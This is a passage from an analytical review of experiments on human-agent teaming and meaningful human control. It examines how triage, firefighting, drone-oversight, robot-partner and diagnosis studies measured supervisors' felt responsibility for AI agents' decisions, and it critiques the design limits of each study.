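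*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) sets out four such patterns for moral decisions, with surgical robots and surveillance drones as examples. In the most autonomous pattern, the agent decides alone after a step called value elicitation. Someone asks the person which moral considerations matter to her, or has her choose between test cases, and builds the answers into the agent's decision rules. People take no further part until the elicitation is repeated.

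Value elicitation is therefore control that a person exercises beforehand. Its main advantage in the 2020 paper is that people can trace every moral decision back to an elicitation they controlled. This works only if the method captures the person's values and the agent applies them faithfully, and according to the paper, adequate elicitation may prove impossible. It is also hard to know when to repeat the elicitation. Traceability is more useful for an inquiry into a decision than for making the supervisor feel responsible for it. Even if a hospital could show that a man was sent home because of an answer the nurse gave on Monday, she could still feel that the agent sent him home.

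### Seven professionals and three designs

The seven professionals attended individual sessions of about two hours in November 2020. Van der Waa and colleagues call them ambulance nurses in one place, but elsewhere describe four people who had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three who worked in hospitals.

Each participant played the doctor in an emergency unit and sent sixteen fictitious patients per round to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The screen showed each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, profession and family situation. Patients got sicker while they waited, so delaying a hard choice was not safe. After a first round alone, participants worked with three agents.

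- In the *advice design*, the agent showed the patient's chances of survival with each kind of care and recommended one. The participant made every decision.
- In the *divided design*, the agent handled ordinary cases and passed the participant those in which equally ranked patients competed for one bed. The participant could overrule the division.
- In the *autonomous design*, the agent decided every case after a fixed pause. The participant could ask for explanations but could not change anything.

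Before the divided design, participants filled in the questionnaire that set the rules for both later agents. Its four questions were about whether to prioritize patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. The agent gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each priority the participant had chosen. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care if there was a bed, those with at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

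After each round, participants rated several statements from 1 to 5, including "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients". The average was 4.58 in the advice design, where four people chose 5 and three chose 4. It was 4.16 in the divided design, which only six people completed because of a technical fault. Given the average and spread, two of those six must have chosen 5, three 4 and one 3. The difference between the designs therefore amounts to one or two people choosing a lower rating.

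The interviews showed a much sharper contrast. All seven interviewees were uncomfortable with the autonomous design and stressed that they could not overrule the agent. Four said the pace gave them no overview and no motivation to supervise. One did not feel part of a team because they had no role in the decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues report that participants did not feel responsible for what the agent decided, and that none of them saw the questionnaire as a way to control the agent. They concluded that how responsible people feel for an agent's decisions depends on how involved they are in those decisions.

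### How far the conclusion holds

The questionnaire measured how responsible participants felt for the patients' well-being, while the main interview finding concerns the agent's decisions. In the divided design, participants rated their responsibility for the patients at 4.16 out of 5, yet van der Waa and colleagues report that they did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions in that design either. Professionals can apparently feel responsible for how patients fare without feeling responsible for the agent's assignments.

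The paper gives no average rating for the autonomous design, only the statement that participants felt least responsible for patients there. The average could have fallen from 4.16 to 3.9 or to 1. The summary of the interviews is also inconsistent about how many participants preferred the advice design, giving three in one passage, five in another and all seven in a third.

All participants used the designs in the same order, with the autonomous one last. By then most had worked through 48 patients under time pressure, so they may have been tired or no longer troubled by simulated deaths. They had also just used an agent whose division of the work they could overrule, which would make losing that power more noticeable. Both effects would make people seem more detached in the autonomous design than if they had used it first.

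Several things changed at once when participants moved to the autonomous design, and this matters more than the order. Participants stopped making decisions, could no longer overrule the agent, and had to follow it as it worked faster than they could read. One of them remarked that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Someone who cannot keep up has a reason not to feel responsible, regardless of who makes the decisions.

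Being unable to intervene is another reason to feel less responsible. Even the one participant who liked the autonomous design best wanted it only if the human could overrule the agent. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, people also felt less responsible when they had only one action to select than when they had two or more. The triage study covers supervisors who cannot intervene, so it does not show how responsible a nurse would feel if she watched the same agent and had both a working override and enough time to use it.

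Van der Waa and colleagues give two explanations. In their conclusion, they emphasize involvement in the decisions. In their abstract, they emphasize delay, saying that participants felt in control and responsible when the effects of their actions appeared quickly, and less so when the effects came much later. If involvement matters, designers have to give people decisions to make, but if delay matters, an agent could show the nurse, while she is still filling in the questionnaire, which patients each answer would send home. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the only form of control with delayed effects was also the only one that involved no decisions about patients.

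It is also a weak test of whether setting rules makes people feel responsible, because participants set so few. Suppose a participant gives priority to patients under 60 and to parents. A 70-year-old man with severe symptoms and no children loses half a point, which leaves him with 2.5, and he still qualifies for intensive care. If the participant also gives priority to medical staff and the man is an accountant, he has 2.25 points and goes to the ward. No combination of answers could move a patient by more than one level of care, and if a participant wanted no priorities, the agent went by symptoms alone. Participants also had no say in the hardest choice in the task, when two patients tied for the last bed, because the researchers had written a rule that the autonomous agent would give it to the first of them.

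Participants also couldn't revise their answers after seeing the results. The pattern has people repeat the elicitation after every task, but in the experiment the autonomous round came last. By Baum and Laux's criterion, someone who can't look at the results and change the limits takes part in design, not oversight. So the professionals had good reason not to see the questionnaire as control. A nurse who wrote detailed rules, watched the results for a week and then rewrote the rules might feel differently.

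Participants disowned the agent's decisions even though they were told to stay critical because they were responsible for its behaviour, which strengthens the conclusion. This fits Hackman and Oldham's view that giving people a responsible title changes little if they have no discretion, although there was no comparison group that worked without the instruction.

The questionnaire did affect some participants' trust in the agent. In the divided design, two participants noticed that the agent was following their answers and concluded that they could safely leave its patients to it. In the autonomous design, two people also gave the match between the agent's decisions and their answers as a reason for trusting it. Setting the rules may therefore make supervisors more willing to stop watching the agent, although it is meant to do nearly the opposite. One participant added that the agent could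 follow their answers and still make decisions they disagreed with.

### Being supported and collaborating

In van der Waa and colleagues' study, participants felt most in control and gave the highest responsibility ratings with the advice design, though they felt supported by the agent and not that they were collaborating with it. With the autonomous design, they did not feel they were collaborating with the agent or in control. Van der Waa and colleagues say that participants felt more in control the more they felt they were collaborating with the agent, which fits the results for the autonomous design but not the advice design.

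An agent that supports a nurse gives her information for a decision that remains hers, while one that collaborates with her does part of the job itself, which limits what she can do. Participants in the divided design complained about this limit. If the agent filled the last intensive care bed, they could no longer give it to one of their own patients, so they felt they had to watch the agent's cases as well as their own. Five of the six participants had trouble keeping an overview.

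Working more closely with an agent may therefore make a person feel less responsible. The small drop from 4.58 to 4.16 is only weak evidence of this, because so few people took part. Still, designers can't assume that making an agent feel like a teammate will make supervisors feel answerable for outcomes.

Participants who felt responsible in the advice design did not always judge independently. Many took the agent's disagreement as a sign to change their decision, because they assumed that its advice reflected what doctors in general would do. One remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people with no medical expertise, whom the researchers had asked to assign the same patients as if beds were unlimited. By Douer and Meyer's measure, a participant who always switched to the agent's choice would have had no share in the outcome, but she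 could still have given the highest rating for responsibility because she had pressed the button each time.

### The same designs with lay participants

In *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) gave a similar triage task to 21 people with no medical background, most of them in their twenties. Each participant did a first round alone and then used the three designs in random order, which removed the problem of order. Each round again had sixteen patients, for three intensive care beds and six ward beds. The study took place in February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19 in the Netherlands, when newspapers were discussing what hospitals would do if beds ran out. Participants therefore probably took the subject seriously, even though they were only acting as doctors.

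The participants' own values counted for more than in the earlier study. The agent started from the patient's symptoms, then adjusted the score for fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status. A patient with severe symptoms qualified for intensive care only if these five characteristics together did not lower his score. Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of two patients with the same moderate symptoms and the same low fitness, scored for a participant who favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian of 28 scores 1.2 and is sent home, while a married nurse of 62 scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed. Participants could hardly have foreseen these outcomes, because they were asked only whether a characteristic should matter and in which direction.

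After each round, participants answered a questionnaire on what the researchers call moral load, the effort of considering and applying moral principles. Moral load was lower with the autonomous agent than in each of the other three rounds, and the differences were statistically significant. At first sight this confirms that people who only watch feel less responsible, and without the fixed order. The score is the average of participants' agreement with four statements, however, and only the first of them concerns responsibility. The statements were that the participant

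- felt responsible for how the patients fared
- had to choose in cases that the guidelines did not settle
- had to make decisions that he or she would rather avoid in reality
- was uneasy about some of these decisions.

Someone who watches an autonomous agent makes no choices about patients, so she has little reason to agree with the last three statements. If her agreement with each of those fell by one point and her sense of responsibility stayed the same, her moral load would still fall by 0.75 points. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not report the responsibility statement separately, so their result could mean that watching makes people feel less responsible, or only that it spares them difficult choices.

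Self-rated control did not differ significantly between the designs, which seems to contradict the professionals' complaints. But none of the four statements in this score is about whether participants could influence the agent. Two are about overview and time pressure, and two are about whether participants' decisions led to a good distribution of care. As van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge, a participant could feel powerless over the agent and still think that it had distributed the beds well. They also suspect that some people answered only for the decisions they had made themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that people feel as much in control when they watch as when they decide.

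The researchers also measured whether decisions followed the triage guidelines. An ambulance nurse with more than twenty years' experience judged in advance which kinds of care would be acceptable for each patient. Overall, 54% of decisions complied. Compliance was highest in the divided design, followed by the advice design, and was not significantly higher with the autonomous agent than when participants worked alone. More simulated patients also survived in the advice and divided designs than in the others.

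The overall figure is low partly because the nurse judged each case separately, without regard to how many beds were left. A participant who saved an intensive care bed for a sicker patient later could break the guidelines for the current patient and do more good overall. Van den Bosch and colleagues treat compliance as evidence that the human has control, but nobody could influence the autonomous agent once it had started. The compliance figure for that design mostly reflects how the researchers programmed the agent and how well that programming suited the patients who came in.

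Participants' decisions bore no relation to the values they had stated, which is the most awkward result for value elicitation. The researchers scored each decision as +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it did neither. The averages were close to zero in every round, including those in which participants made all the decisions themselves. Perhaps the participants had no real views about marital status and triage, or the patient cards were too abstract for participants to apply their views. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame their method, because direct questions do not make people reflect as a real dilemma would.

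The scoring may also be at fault. The autonomous agent had the participants' values built into its rules, yet its decisions averaged −0.14, which makes them seem to go slightly against those values. A measure that gives this result can't show much about whether people act on their own values.

If a person's answers to a questionnaire don't match what she would do when faced with two patients and one bed, an agent that follows them isn't carrying out her wishes, and she would be right not to recognise its decisions as her own. Van den Bosch and colleagues infer from the two triage studies that control exercised beforehand adds little to meaningful human control. The studies support this for short questionnaires about patients' social characteristics, but they don't show whether it holds for a nurse who writes rules about the cases she treats every day.

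### Two firefighting agents

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) studied a version of the divided design with 72 participants, most of whom were young and had a university degree. For up to fifteen minutes, participants worked with a simulated robot that searched a burning building for victims. The task was modelled on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with a real robot. From time to time someone had to decide whether to keep searching or fight the fire, whether to put out a fire or evacuate people first, and whether to send firefighters into danger to find the source of the fire or rescue a victim.

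The agent decided who should make each decision. It predicted how morally sensitive the situation was on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas based on ratings from 54 people. For sending in a firefighter to rescue someone, the formula was

M = 6.47 − 0.050 R − 1.91 T − 0.48 D

M is the moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. If R is 40, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source, the sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.00, or 4.47. If the temperature were below the threshold, the sensitivity would be 2.56.

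Each participant worked with two agents in turn. The less autonomous agent handed over every decision with a sensitivity above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5.0. The rescue decision had a sensitivity of 4.47, so the less autonomous agent would leave it to the participant and the more autonomous one would make it. Over the whole experiment, the less autonomous agent left 70.62% of decisions to the participant and the more autonomous one 18.58%. Participants could take over any decision the agent had kept, or return one it had handed over.

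That is a large difference in how much people took part, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy. Participants as a whole did agree more often with how the less autonomous agent divided the work, and they rated it as more ethical and sincere. But the 22 who noticed the difference and preferred more involvement were fewer than a third of all participants. People's involvement may have to change a lot before they see their own role differently.

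### The control score

Verhagen and colleagues measured meaningful human control with a single score made up of five components, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Component | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Exercise of control | Seven statements about workload, comfort, results and feeling responsible |
| Involvement | A quiz on the state of the building and the rescue |
| Understanding of the agent | A quiz on what the agent had found and how it allocated decisions |
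| Interaction with the agent | How often the participant intervened, or held back, as the researchers thought right |
| Understanding of responsibility | The average of two ratings, of the participant's own moral responsibility and the agent's |

The final score is the lowest of the five component scores, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. "Involvement" here means knowing what is going on, so a passive but attentive observer could score well on it.

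Participants scored an average of 50.58% with the less autonomous agent and 46.90% with the more autonomous one. The difference is statistically significant but small, and we can learn very little from it about felt responsibility, because the final score was the lowest of five components and responsibility was the lowest in only about 12% of cases. Understanding of the agent was the lowest in about 39%. The agents differed most clearly in the interaction component, which was hardly ever the lowest with the less autonomous agent but was the lowest in about 19% of cases with the more autonomous one. By the researchers' standard, participants should have taken many decisions back from the more autonomous agent, but they mostly did not.

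The responsibility component is also hard to interpret on its own. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible they held themselves for bad outcomes, such as the loss of victims, and how responsible they held the agent. Verhagen and colleagues averaged the two ratings. Unless they reversed the agent's rating, which they do not mention doing, someone who takes all the responsibility (7 for herself, 1 for the agent) gets an average of 4, and so does someone who puts it all on the agent. Only a participant who holds both fully responsible gets the top score, although the purpose of meaningful human control is to keep responsibility with people.

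The paper reports participants' ratings of their own responsibility only as part of the combined score. Reported separately, these ratings would have been the most direct evidence in any of the three studies, because they concern bad outcomes and 72 people gave them for two agents that differed greatly in how much they left to humans.

The statement about feeling responsible for people's well-being was also grouped differently across the studies. Van der Waa and colleagues listed it among their statements on control and reported it for two of their three designs. Van den Bosch and colleagues moved it to moral load, and Verhagen and colleagues moved it back to control, with firefighters now included among the people at risk. In Verhagen and colleagues' score, time pressure and difficulty in keeping an overview count against control, so a participant who feels responsible and therefore tries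 to watch everything scores higher on one statement and lower on others. Because the statement was grouped with others, the two larger studies have no separate figure for felt responsibility, and the only published averages come from seven people.

### Explaining consequences

Verhagen and colleagues also varied how the agents explained themselves. Whenever an agent allocated a decision, all participants saw the situation, the options and the predicted moral sensitivity. One group saw nothing more. A second also saw how much each feature, such as the temperature, contributed to the prediction. A third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

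People who saw the consequences overrode the agent's allocations more often than either of the other groups, mainly by assigning decisions to themselves. With the more autonomous agent, they did so more often as the predicted sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such trend. The overall link between type of explanation and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). That figure implies roughly 1,900 allocations, so even a weak link could be statistically significant.

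Verhagen and colleagues interpret this as people taking on greater moral responsibility. Bandura's theory would lead us to expect that, since people find it harder to disown harm they can plainly see. But people can take a decision back for reasons other than feeling responsible. A list of possible harms may make a participant doubt the agent's competence or disagree with what she thinks it will choose. Seeing the arguments for both options may also make her think the experimenters expect her to weigh them herself.

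The researchers interviewed 22 participants about their reasons. Concerns about human control and responsibility came up five times among people who had seen the consequences, four times among those who had seen the contributions of each feature, and not at all among those who had seen neither. This partly supports the researchers' interpretation, but the group that saw feature contributions raised these concerns almost as often as the group that saw consequences, and it took back fewer decisions. The group that saw consequences also mentioned the agent's abilities, and how well it matched their own views, as often as responsibility. One participant explained that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", but a person can hold that opinion about agents without feeling answerable for the particular fire they are dealing with.

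Leaving a decision with the agent is just as ambiguous, since a participant may accept responsibility for having trusted it. In the range where the researchers thought people should step in, participants took back only 27% of the decisions the more autonomous agent kept, though this varied greatly between people. Those who explained why they had not intervened mostly said they trusted the agent.

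A better test would compare how responsible participants in the three groups held themselves after each task. Those ratings were part of the control score, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on that score. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that explaining consequences makes people somewhat more likely to step in, which may be reason enough to do it, but much weaker evidence that it makes them feel more responsible.

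### Later work from the same researchers

This research has continued, mostly with new designs and tools. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) propose five patterns for military settings. They treat control as a matter of degree, which depends on the situation and on what the available people and machines can do. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (September 2026) combine team design patterns with levels of automation to give designers a shared language.

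Verhagen's doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), includes the firefighting experiment and repeats the conclusion that people take on greater moral responsibility when agents explain potential consequences. It also describes a firefighting robot that proposes where to go next, explains why and drives there itself, so nobody has to steer it by camera through smoke. The operator helps choose the route but does not drive. None of the triage designs covered this arrangement.

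## Experiments that ask people how responsible they feel

The autonomous triage design changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the study which of them made the health professionals feel less responsible. Experimenters can separate the effects of such changes by randomly assigning people to groups that differ in one respect and asking everyone the same question. The experiment on supervisors that comes closest to this is about drones.

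### Overseeing a drone

For *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and four colleagues at Saarland University and the University of Freiburg recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant oversaw a simulated delivery drone that flew by itself. They watched ten 40-second videos from the drone's camera, along with readings such as altitude, battery level and distance to the nearest obstacle. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a problem, such as strong wind, a broken camera or trees ahead. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six possible actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

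One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe and left four, two or one. According to *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a fuller paper on the same experiment, exactly one action would save the drone in each of the first nine trials, and the system never removed it. For the groups with two or four options, the system also left tempting wrong actions, the ones people in an earlier study had picked most often. After each trial, participants gave reasons for their choice and learned whether the drone had survived.

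In the tenth trial, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one before answering questions about it. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". They also rated whether they had caused the crash, could have prevented or foreseen it, and understood why it happened.

People with a single option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six options, and those three groups did not differ significantly. People with a single option also gave lower ratings for causation and knowledge. The paper shows these ratings only as box plots, but its test statistics suggest that the number of options accounts for roughly 36% of the variation in people's ranked ratings of their own responsibility, 21% for causation and 6% for knowledge.

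People in the single-option group felt less responsible themselves, but they did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all four groups. According to the abstract, so were ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six, without giving its direction. That difference was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation. This fits Baum and colleagues' view that responsibility is not a fixed sum.

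In the first nine trials, people with one option saved the most drones because the only action they could select was the right one. The other three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Faas and colleagues' regression suggests that people with six options got about 33% correct in the first trial, against 48% for people with two, but had caught up by the ninth. People with two options would have scored about 48% by guessing, but they improved later, so they were not guessing throughout.

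### A threshold or a gradient

The results suggest that people feel responsible once they have some real choice, and that adding further options makes little difference. If felt responsibility instead increased steadily with the number of options, it should have risen from one option to two, two to four, and four to six.

Douer and Meyer's formula shows how steep such a gradient could be. Suppose each of the six actions occurs equally often and people choose equally often among the options they have. Someone with all six options has log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, of freedom. Four options leave 2 bits, two leave 1 bit, and one leaves none. Dividing each figure by 2.58 gives the person's share in choosing the action. The table lists these shares beside perceived autonomy, on a scale from 1 to 7, as estimated from the regression in *Give Me a Choice*.

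| Selectable actions | Person's share | Autonomy after the ninth trial | Autonomy after the final crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Two | 39% | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 77% | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 100% | 5.05 | 4.79 |

If people felt responsible in proportion to their share, those with two options should have felt much less responsible than those with six. But the autonomy ratings after the crash, from the same questionnaire as the responsibility ratings, fit a gradual change that levels off as well as they fit a single step. The differences among the last three groups may be due to chance. The researchers planned the sample to detect medium-sized differences, and with just under 70 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small, gradual change in felt responsibility.

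Even people with only one selectable action formally had a choice, because they could also reject every action. Participants rarely did so. *Don't blame me* reports 50 rejections among about 2,800 decisions in one place and 44 in another, with 22 coming from the single-option group. The paper calls this option a pseudo-choice because rejecting everything left the drone to crash, and having it evidently did not make people feel very responsible.

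Yet the additional actions that the other groups could select were just as useless. All but one of them failed in the first nine trials, and all of them failed in the tenth. Participants didn't know this, so someone who could choose between two buttons could believe that the other one would have saved the drone, while someone with only one button could not. In the tenth trial, people with several options felt more responsible than people with one, even though nobody could have prevented the crash. Felt responsibility may therefore depend on perceived control.

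A designer could exploit this by adding options that look plausible but do nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against this, because supervisors would feel responsible without being able to prevent harm. They also point out that an agent could leave the supervisor with one suitable action and one obviously unsuitable one. They didn't test this, but a supervisor might not see that as a choice.

The single-option condition also comes close to testing what happens when people carry out an action that someone else has chosen. Participants still had to press the button, and the drone would have crashed if they hadn't. They were in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, yet they felt less responsible. This fits Milgram's claim that people must sense that an action came from themselves to feel responsible for it. It also suggests that making a nurse approve every assignment will achieve little if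 she has no workable alternative.

### What the drone experiment leaves open

The groups also differed in their experience before the last trial. People with one option had normally seen nine drones saved before the last one crashed, whereas many people in the other groups had already crashed drones by choosing wrongly. The single-option group therefore had reason to credit the system for the successes and to see the crash as a malfunction, while the others had learned that their own mistakes caused crashes. These experiences could make the groups feel different levels of responsibility even if the number of options in the last trial had no effect. The researchers could have checked this by asking about responsibility after an earlier crash, or by letting the single-option system fail a few times before the last trial.

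An aid that never removes the right answer is also unusual. If the aid sometimes did, people given a single option might become suspicious and start to reject it. Whether they then felt more responsible would probably depend on what happened after they rejected it. If they got manual control of the drone, they would have a real alternative and might answer like everyone else.

The experiment was a simulation in which nobody could be hurt, and the participants were presumably not drone pilots. Faas and colleagues suspect that restrictions would bother expert pilots more than professional overseers, who may be used to intervening only at certain points. Participants also faced ten emergencies in about 40 minutes, far more than a real supervisor should see. People who watch uneventful flights for weeks may feel detached no matter how many controls they have.

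All participants acted in every trial, so the experiment has no group that only watched. It also restricted only one kind of freedom. Zhang, Sankaran and Aarts propose in *A functional analysis of personal autonomy* that people's experience of agency depends on whether they can determine what to do, when to act and how to act. The drone system restricted what people could do, while the timing was fixed for everyone at seven seconds at the end of each video. A supervisor who can step in at any time but only in one way, such as with an emergency stop, might answer differently from the single-option group.

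People can rate someone else as less responsible with each increase in an AI's role. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 people read about a legal decision that turned out badly. Their average rating of the human reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 out of 7 as the AI's part grew. But they weren't rating their own responsibility, and the three stories also differed in the reviewer's authority and chances to intervene.

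The threshold also rests on a single experiment, although three papers describe it. *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings on autonomy and performance from the same 274 people, so the papers do not replicate one another. The questionnaire also asked about blame, deserved punishment and control over the crash, but *Don't blame me* does not report those answers. They would help show whether participants took "responsible" to mean more than having caused the crash.

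### A robot as boss, colleague or subordinate

The drone researchers adapted their question about responsibility from a much older experiment, which varied people's titles but not their options. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, had 292 students spend about 20 minutes collecting parts in a mock depot with a partner called Chip. The student read out each item on a list, Chip said which drawer held it, and the student put it in a bin that Chip carried. Chip was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a metal casing. The written instructions described Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate.

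A man in the next room steered the robot and spoke for it. About a fifth of the students who worked with it suspected something like this, but excluding them did not change the pattern of results. Every pair received the same scores, which ranged from 72% to 100% per bin, so that everyone saw some success and some failure. Students then answered five questions about responsibility, such as how much they felt it was their job to perform well. The averages, out of 7, were as follows.

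| Chip's title | Man | Human-like robot | Machine-like robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.65 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Peer | 4.85 | 4.68 | 4.92 |
| Supervisor | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.88 |

Hinds and colleagues expected people to feel less responsible under a robot supervisor. Across both robots, average ratings of responsibility were in the expected order, at 4.74 with a supervisor, 4.80 with a peer and 4.94 with a subordinate, but the difference was not significant. With the human partner, the averages went in the opposite direction. Whether the partner was a man or a robot also made little difference, with averages of 4.81 and 4.83.

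The students noticed the titles, since they rated their own leadership lower with a supervisor than with a subordinate. But the titles did not change the work. The student held the list and set the pace in every condition, and even a robot "supervisor" carried the bins. The result is therefore consistent with Hackman and Oldham's theory, but it offers little evidence about a robot that actually gives orders.

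The robot's appearance did make a difference. Students felt more responsible with the machine-like robot (5.02) than with the human-like one (4.64), and most responsible when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. Hinds and colleagues suggest that people cede responsibility to a robot that resembles a person. If so, students should have felt no more responsible with a human partner than with the human-like robot, but they averaged 4.81 with the human. The human-like robot also wasn't very lifelike. In a pilot study, it scored 3.69 out of 7 for human likeness, against 2.90 for the machine-like one.

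Students who relied on Chip more did not feel noticeably less responsible (the correlation was −0.06). So people can take an agent's advice and still feel that the job is just as much theirs. But the questions were mostly about the duty to do well, which a person can feel before anything has gone wrong, whereas the drone participants answered for a crash that had already happened. The duty to do well is closer to what the philosopher Hans Jonas called the sense of responsibility, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes as thinking ahead about the purpose and consequences of one's actions.

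### Sharing a selfish decision with a computer

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) tested whether people can share responsibility with a computer, as Darley and Latané's bystanders could with other people. They used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. The dictator could take €12 and leave the recipient €2, or give everyone €10.

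Some dictators decided alone. Others were paired with a second human dictator, and the selfish division went ahead only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer made the second dictator's choice, but a person still held that role and received the money. The computer chose the selfish option as often as human dictators had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this. A dictator therefore had the same influence on the outcome and the same expectations about the other choice whether the partner was a person or a computer. Of the 399 participants, about 60 in each version were dictators who made a decision.

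Before learning the result, dictators rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those who decided alone rated it 14 points higher than those who decided with another person (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Dictators with a computer partner rated it 2 points lower than those with a human partner, which was not a significant difference. The interval, from 9 points lower to 4 points higher, makes a large difference unlikely.

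People with a computer partner felt about as responsible as people with a human partner, and both groups felt less responsible than people who decided alone. Dictators with a computer partner may have felt this way because they noticed that the outcome depended less on them, not because they thought the computer could take the blame. If a partner chooses the selfish option half the time, a dictator who chooses it brings about the selfish division only half the time. A supervisor who divides decisions with an agent could feel less responsible for the same reason, even while seeing the agent as only a machine.

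The versions did not differ significantly in how responsible dictators felt for the recipient's pay, how guilty they expected to feel about the selfish division, or how often they chose it, though they chose it most often with a human partner and least often alone. The one clear effect of the computer was that dictators felt 19 points more responsible for the pay of the person in the second dictator's seat. That person could do nothing when the computer chose, and people apparently feel more responsible for someone who has no say.

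The abstract of the 2018 paper reports no treatment effect on perceived responsibility or guilt, whereas the abstract of an earlier conference version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reports "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility". The 2018 results can support either statement, depending on which groups and which question the reader considers. Researchers also still disagree about what to expect. The lending experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, where people only imagine sharing a decision, started from the hypothesis that people paired with an AI would take more responsibility than those paired with a colleague.

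People can also delegate a decision entirely. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people in two experiments a choice between paying for one child's mosquito net and paying for vitamin A supplements for seven children. For most of them, one decision in ten led to a real donation. Participants could decide themselves or delegate, some to an AI and others to another participant, and more delegated when the delegate was an AI. They also rated the AI's moral abilities higher when they had the option of delegating to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people use AI delegates to shift responsibility, as they do human ones, and convince themselves that the AI is good at the job. A supervisor who chose to delegate her decisions to an agent may have a similar motive to overrate it.

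### After success and after failure

Bandura's theory predicts that people will deny responsibility for bad outcomes and take credit for good ones. The drone researchers asked about responsibility only after a crash, so their results don't show whether people with one option would have taken credit for the nine rescues. After the ninth trial, when almost everything had gone well, people with one option already felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people with four or six options did. Their detachment was therefore probably more than an excuse they made after the crash, although feeling autonomous is not the same as feeling responsible.

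In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app, which they introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards they told some students that they had come first of 74 players and others that they had come 68th, regardless of their real performance. Students who were told they had come first tended to credit themselves more than the others did, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The two groups did not differ significantly in how they judged the app.

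The result depended on personality. Less sociable students attributed the outcome more to themselves after winning than after losing, a self-serving pattern. But they also saw less intention in the app after losing, when people looking for a scapegoat should have seen more. Among sociable students, the outcome mattered less or had the reverse effect. With 31 participants and several control variables, such patterns can easily arise by chance. The questions were also only loosely related to responsibility, since students rated their own control over the game and whether the app had acted deliberately.

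Kirchkamp and Strobel describe earlier research that may explain why self-serving ratings appear only sometimes. Moon and Nass found in 1998 that people who felt dissimilar to a computer blamed it for failure and took the credit for success, while people who felt similar to it did the opposite. In a later study by Moon, people who had first told the computer something personal were more willing to credit it for a good purchase and less willing to blame it for a bad one. So a supervisor might blame an agent less if it chats with her and learns about her than if it stays silent.

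People can also blame an agent more without feeling much less responsible themselves. Hinds and colleagues found that students blamed robot supervisors significantly more than robot peers or subordinates, and gave them less credit, but felt about as responsible whichever role the robot had. Across all students, those who felt more responsible blamed their partner only slightly less (correlation −0.15).

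### Doctors and other people who take advice

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers. The 96 participants in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) were licensed physicians. They diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, seeing ChatGPT's diagnosis after giving each of their own, and could revise their own if the two differed. One group received no statement about responsibility. The other groups read that responsibility lay fully with the physician, that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally, or that it was "dynamic", with reminders whenever the physician and the AI disagreed.

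| Statement about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Average gap between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
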